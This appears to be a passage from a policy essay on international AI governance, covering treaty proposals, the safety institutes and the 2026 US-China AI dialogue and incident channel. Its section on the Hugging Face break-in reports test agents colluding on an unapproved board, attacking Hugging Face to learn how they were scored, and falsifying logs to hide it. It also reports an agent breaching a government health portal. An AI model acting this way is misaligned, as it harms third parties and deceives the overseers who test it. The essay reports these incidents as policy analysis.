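A body strong enough to stop superintelligence could also abuse its power. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors could each veto a medium-sized training run in France or India. The council might also be able to switch off chips remotely through devices built into them. The United States and China could amend the whole agreement on their own, while other members could only make recommendations. A member wanting to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining members could still attack any project it began afterwards.

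Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of chips and surveillance of researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it might end with a superintelligence that obeys between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it. If superintelligence is still far off, people would live under the surveillance for decades in return for protection they might not yet need. The reply also offers little reassurance to third countries, because Washington and Beijing can restrain each other but may have no reason to limit what they do together.

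The same fear applies more strongly to a joint laboratory, since it would build the dangerous system itself. Miotti and Wasil reply that MAGIC would put powerful AI under democratic oversight and go ahead only when world leaders and experts judged it safe. But a laboratory that included China would answer partly to a government that isn't democratic. The closed buildings, isolated network and security clearances Miotti and Wasil propose would protect the models from theft, but also make it hard for parliaments and journalists to find out what the laboratory was doing.

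Dividing the power would help. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would keep an international laboratory separate from the bodies that decide policy and settle disputes. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory, so it would face the same audits as a company. But the auditors would still need governments willing to enforce a pause, and those governments would own the laboratory and expect to gain from its next model.

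## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have adopted none of these designs. Since 2023 they have signed declarations, set up institutes that test AI models and, in September 2026, promised to tell each other about serious AI incidents. A government that intends to race can easily sign something that requires no sacrifice, so steps that do require one are better evidence that a government would hold back.

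### Bletchley and the safety institutes

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, including rivals the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether accidental or deliberate, and that countries should deal with such risks together. This is close to the "Team Humanity" claim. But the signatories set no limits on AI, appointed no inspectors and committed themselves mainly to further meetings.

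At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when a frontier model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused to.

Nine countries and the European Union linked their AI safety institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

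The member institutes still compare ways of testing models, which is useful, but most of them belong to allied countries. Under the conditional treaty, institutes like these would decide when a country must stop training. Neither the US nor the UK has given its institute that power, even over domestic companies.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the outcomes "modest".

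Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the clearest US-Chinese commitment on AI so far. The newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva talks, which had seemed to achieve nothing, with leading to this statement.

The United States gave up nothing by making the statement, because it had adopted the same policy in 2022 and had been asking China to match it. China probably gave up little too, since few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Neither president promised to keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack or advise on the response. A president could therefore keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and still base it on an AI system's mistake.

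### One agreement in two versions

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments named the dialogue and added an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI events.

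Each government published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI comes seventh.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
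| Status | "Established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry answered only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference matters little as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But if an official took the term literally, none of the 2026 incidents would count, because no superintelligence caused them.

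The governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to etnet, when a reporter suggested that the arrangement reflected the narrower American approach, China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly.

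### What the channel leaves open

Neither government's text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, American negotiators had proposed an alert system before the summit for incidents that threaten national security. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a threat. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, writes that Beijing wants to negotiate as an equal and doesn't want one side to control the definition.

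It is also unclear who would answer calls on an AI hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks for the United States because AI was part of the trade negotiations, and Wang writes that China had not said who would run its end. The 1963 hotline linked governments that could speak for their own armed forces, but an AI hotline would have to pass on news from private companies, which may not have told their own government.

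Three specialists told VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, how the gaps might be filled. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says each country first needs a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Technical staff could handle the messages, perhaps at the existing safety institutes.

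Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thinks the two leaders should talk quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

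### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The best-documented incident of 2026 began with a test of OpenAI's models. METR (August 2026), an American group that evaluates AI systems, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. VOA adds that the agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

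The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The channel did not exist yet, and Washington would have had little reason to use it anyway, because both companies are American. Beijing might have liked a warning, since Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, but nothing in the September agreement clearly entitles it to one. The channel also would not have covered a later case, in which Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That incident crossed a border, but Australia is not a party to the agreement and would have had to rely on its ordinary contacts with Washington.

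Suppose instead that the agents had attacked a similar platform in China on the same dates. From 11 July, Beijing could have reported an intrusion and asked whether the attackers were American. Washington could not have answered, because OpenAI didn't know. The US could have given a useful warning on 20 July at the earliest, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, and only if OpenAI had told the government at once.

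Whether the United States would then have sent the warning depends on which threshold the governments had chosen. The definition also matters in a second case. Wang summarises a CNN report that, during the US conflict with Iran in spring 2026, an AI chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed that the intelligence was baseless.

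| Possible trigger | Break-in at a Chinese platform | Misidentified cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters the other country's systems | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No, because the analyst caught the error |
| An accident in AI research or a deliberate AI attack | Yes | No |
| A national security threat | Depends on who decides | Depends on who decides |

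So the case that came closest to a military clash might not count as an incident. Wang thinks this case led to the channel, because CNN published its report on 18 September, two days before the main round of negotiations. Neither government has confirmed this, and the timing alone is weak evidence, since the two presidents had already agreed in May to talk about AI.

The channel's main value is in preventing misunderstandings. A warning on 20 July could have kept Beijing from mistaking a company's failed test for an American cyberattack, though it could not have stopped the attack itself. Officials on both sides are ready to suspect each other. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", but the Hugging Face attack came from American models. And because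 anyone can download an open Chinese model, a model's country of origin doesn't reveal who is using it.

A government also has reasons not to give a warning. It may reveal what an unreleased model can do and how badly its developer guarded it, so Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington loses 10 points by warning Beijing, and loses 100 if, without a warning, Beijing traces the intrusion itself and takes it for an attack. Washington then does better to warn Beijing if it thinks the chance of Beijing doing so is more than one in ten.

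The channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other side would probably discover anyway, and worst for an escape that leaves no trace abroad, even though such an escape might be the first stage of a loss of control. The Soviet government already had a hotline to Washington when it lied about the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

### What came of the November exchange

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

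*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that he credited Trump with ordering this work. Exchanging test methods would go further than the exchange of "views" agreed in September, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Korea Times had suggested in September that this meeting might be the promised exchange, in which case it took place on time. Reports of the summit mention neither a separate session of the Dialogue nor the opening of the incident channel, although officials could have met without publicity. According to the Chinese government's account in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times), both sides promised greater cooperation on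 AI but announced no major breakthrough.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the promise. In the first, humans would "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation" would start without a person involved. The first would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not.

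China's version was more general. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

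By Bessent's account, this goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It might eventually require both sides to give something up, because both armed forces want autonomous systems. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. But the word "involved" is vague. People were involved at every stage of the operation against the cargo ship, and they nearly boarded it because they believed the chatbot.

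According to Frudd, Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". On the day of the summit, Trump had opposed global rules that might constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What each step costs

| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Does it slow AI development? | Cost to the parties |
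|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | More meetings |
| Institute network, 2024 | No | No | Staff time and some shared methods |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Only politically | No | Very little |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Only to talk | No | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Only to set it up | No | Little until a government has to report something embarrassing |
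| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Only politically | No, though it could limit some weapons | Depends on what counts as "major" and "involved" |

None of these steps reduces what a state could gain by racing. Two governments that don't yet trust each other might begin this way in a stag hunt, but so might two governments in a prisoner's dilemma that both intend to race and want to avoid an accidental war. We therefore can't infer from the agreements which game Washington and Beijing think they are playing. A law requiring American companies to report incidents so that Washington could pass them on to Beijing would be better evidence, as would a Chinese warning about an escape that nobody else had noticed.

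Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise told VOA that a conversation about risk is the most realistic goal for now. Sisson hopes that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The Geneva talks give that hope some support, since they produced no result but were followed by a presidential statement.

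In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) deliberately keep their aims for the dialogue modest. They want it to remain an exchange of technical practice, without negotiations, attended by technical experts as well as senior officials. They would keep export controls off the agenda, which protects the talks from the chip dispute but also excludes what China most wants from Washington.

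Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider bringing chip export controls back into negotiations and loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The United States would give up part of its lead, so Beijing would have more reason to take the offer seriously than any step so far. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington instead further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.
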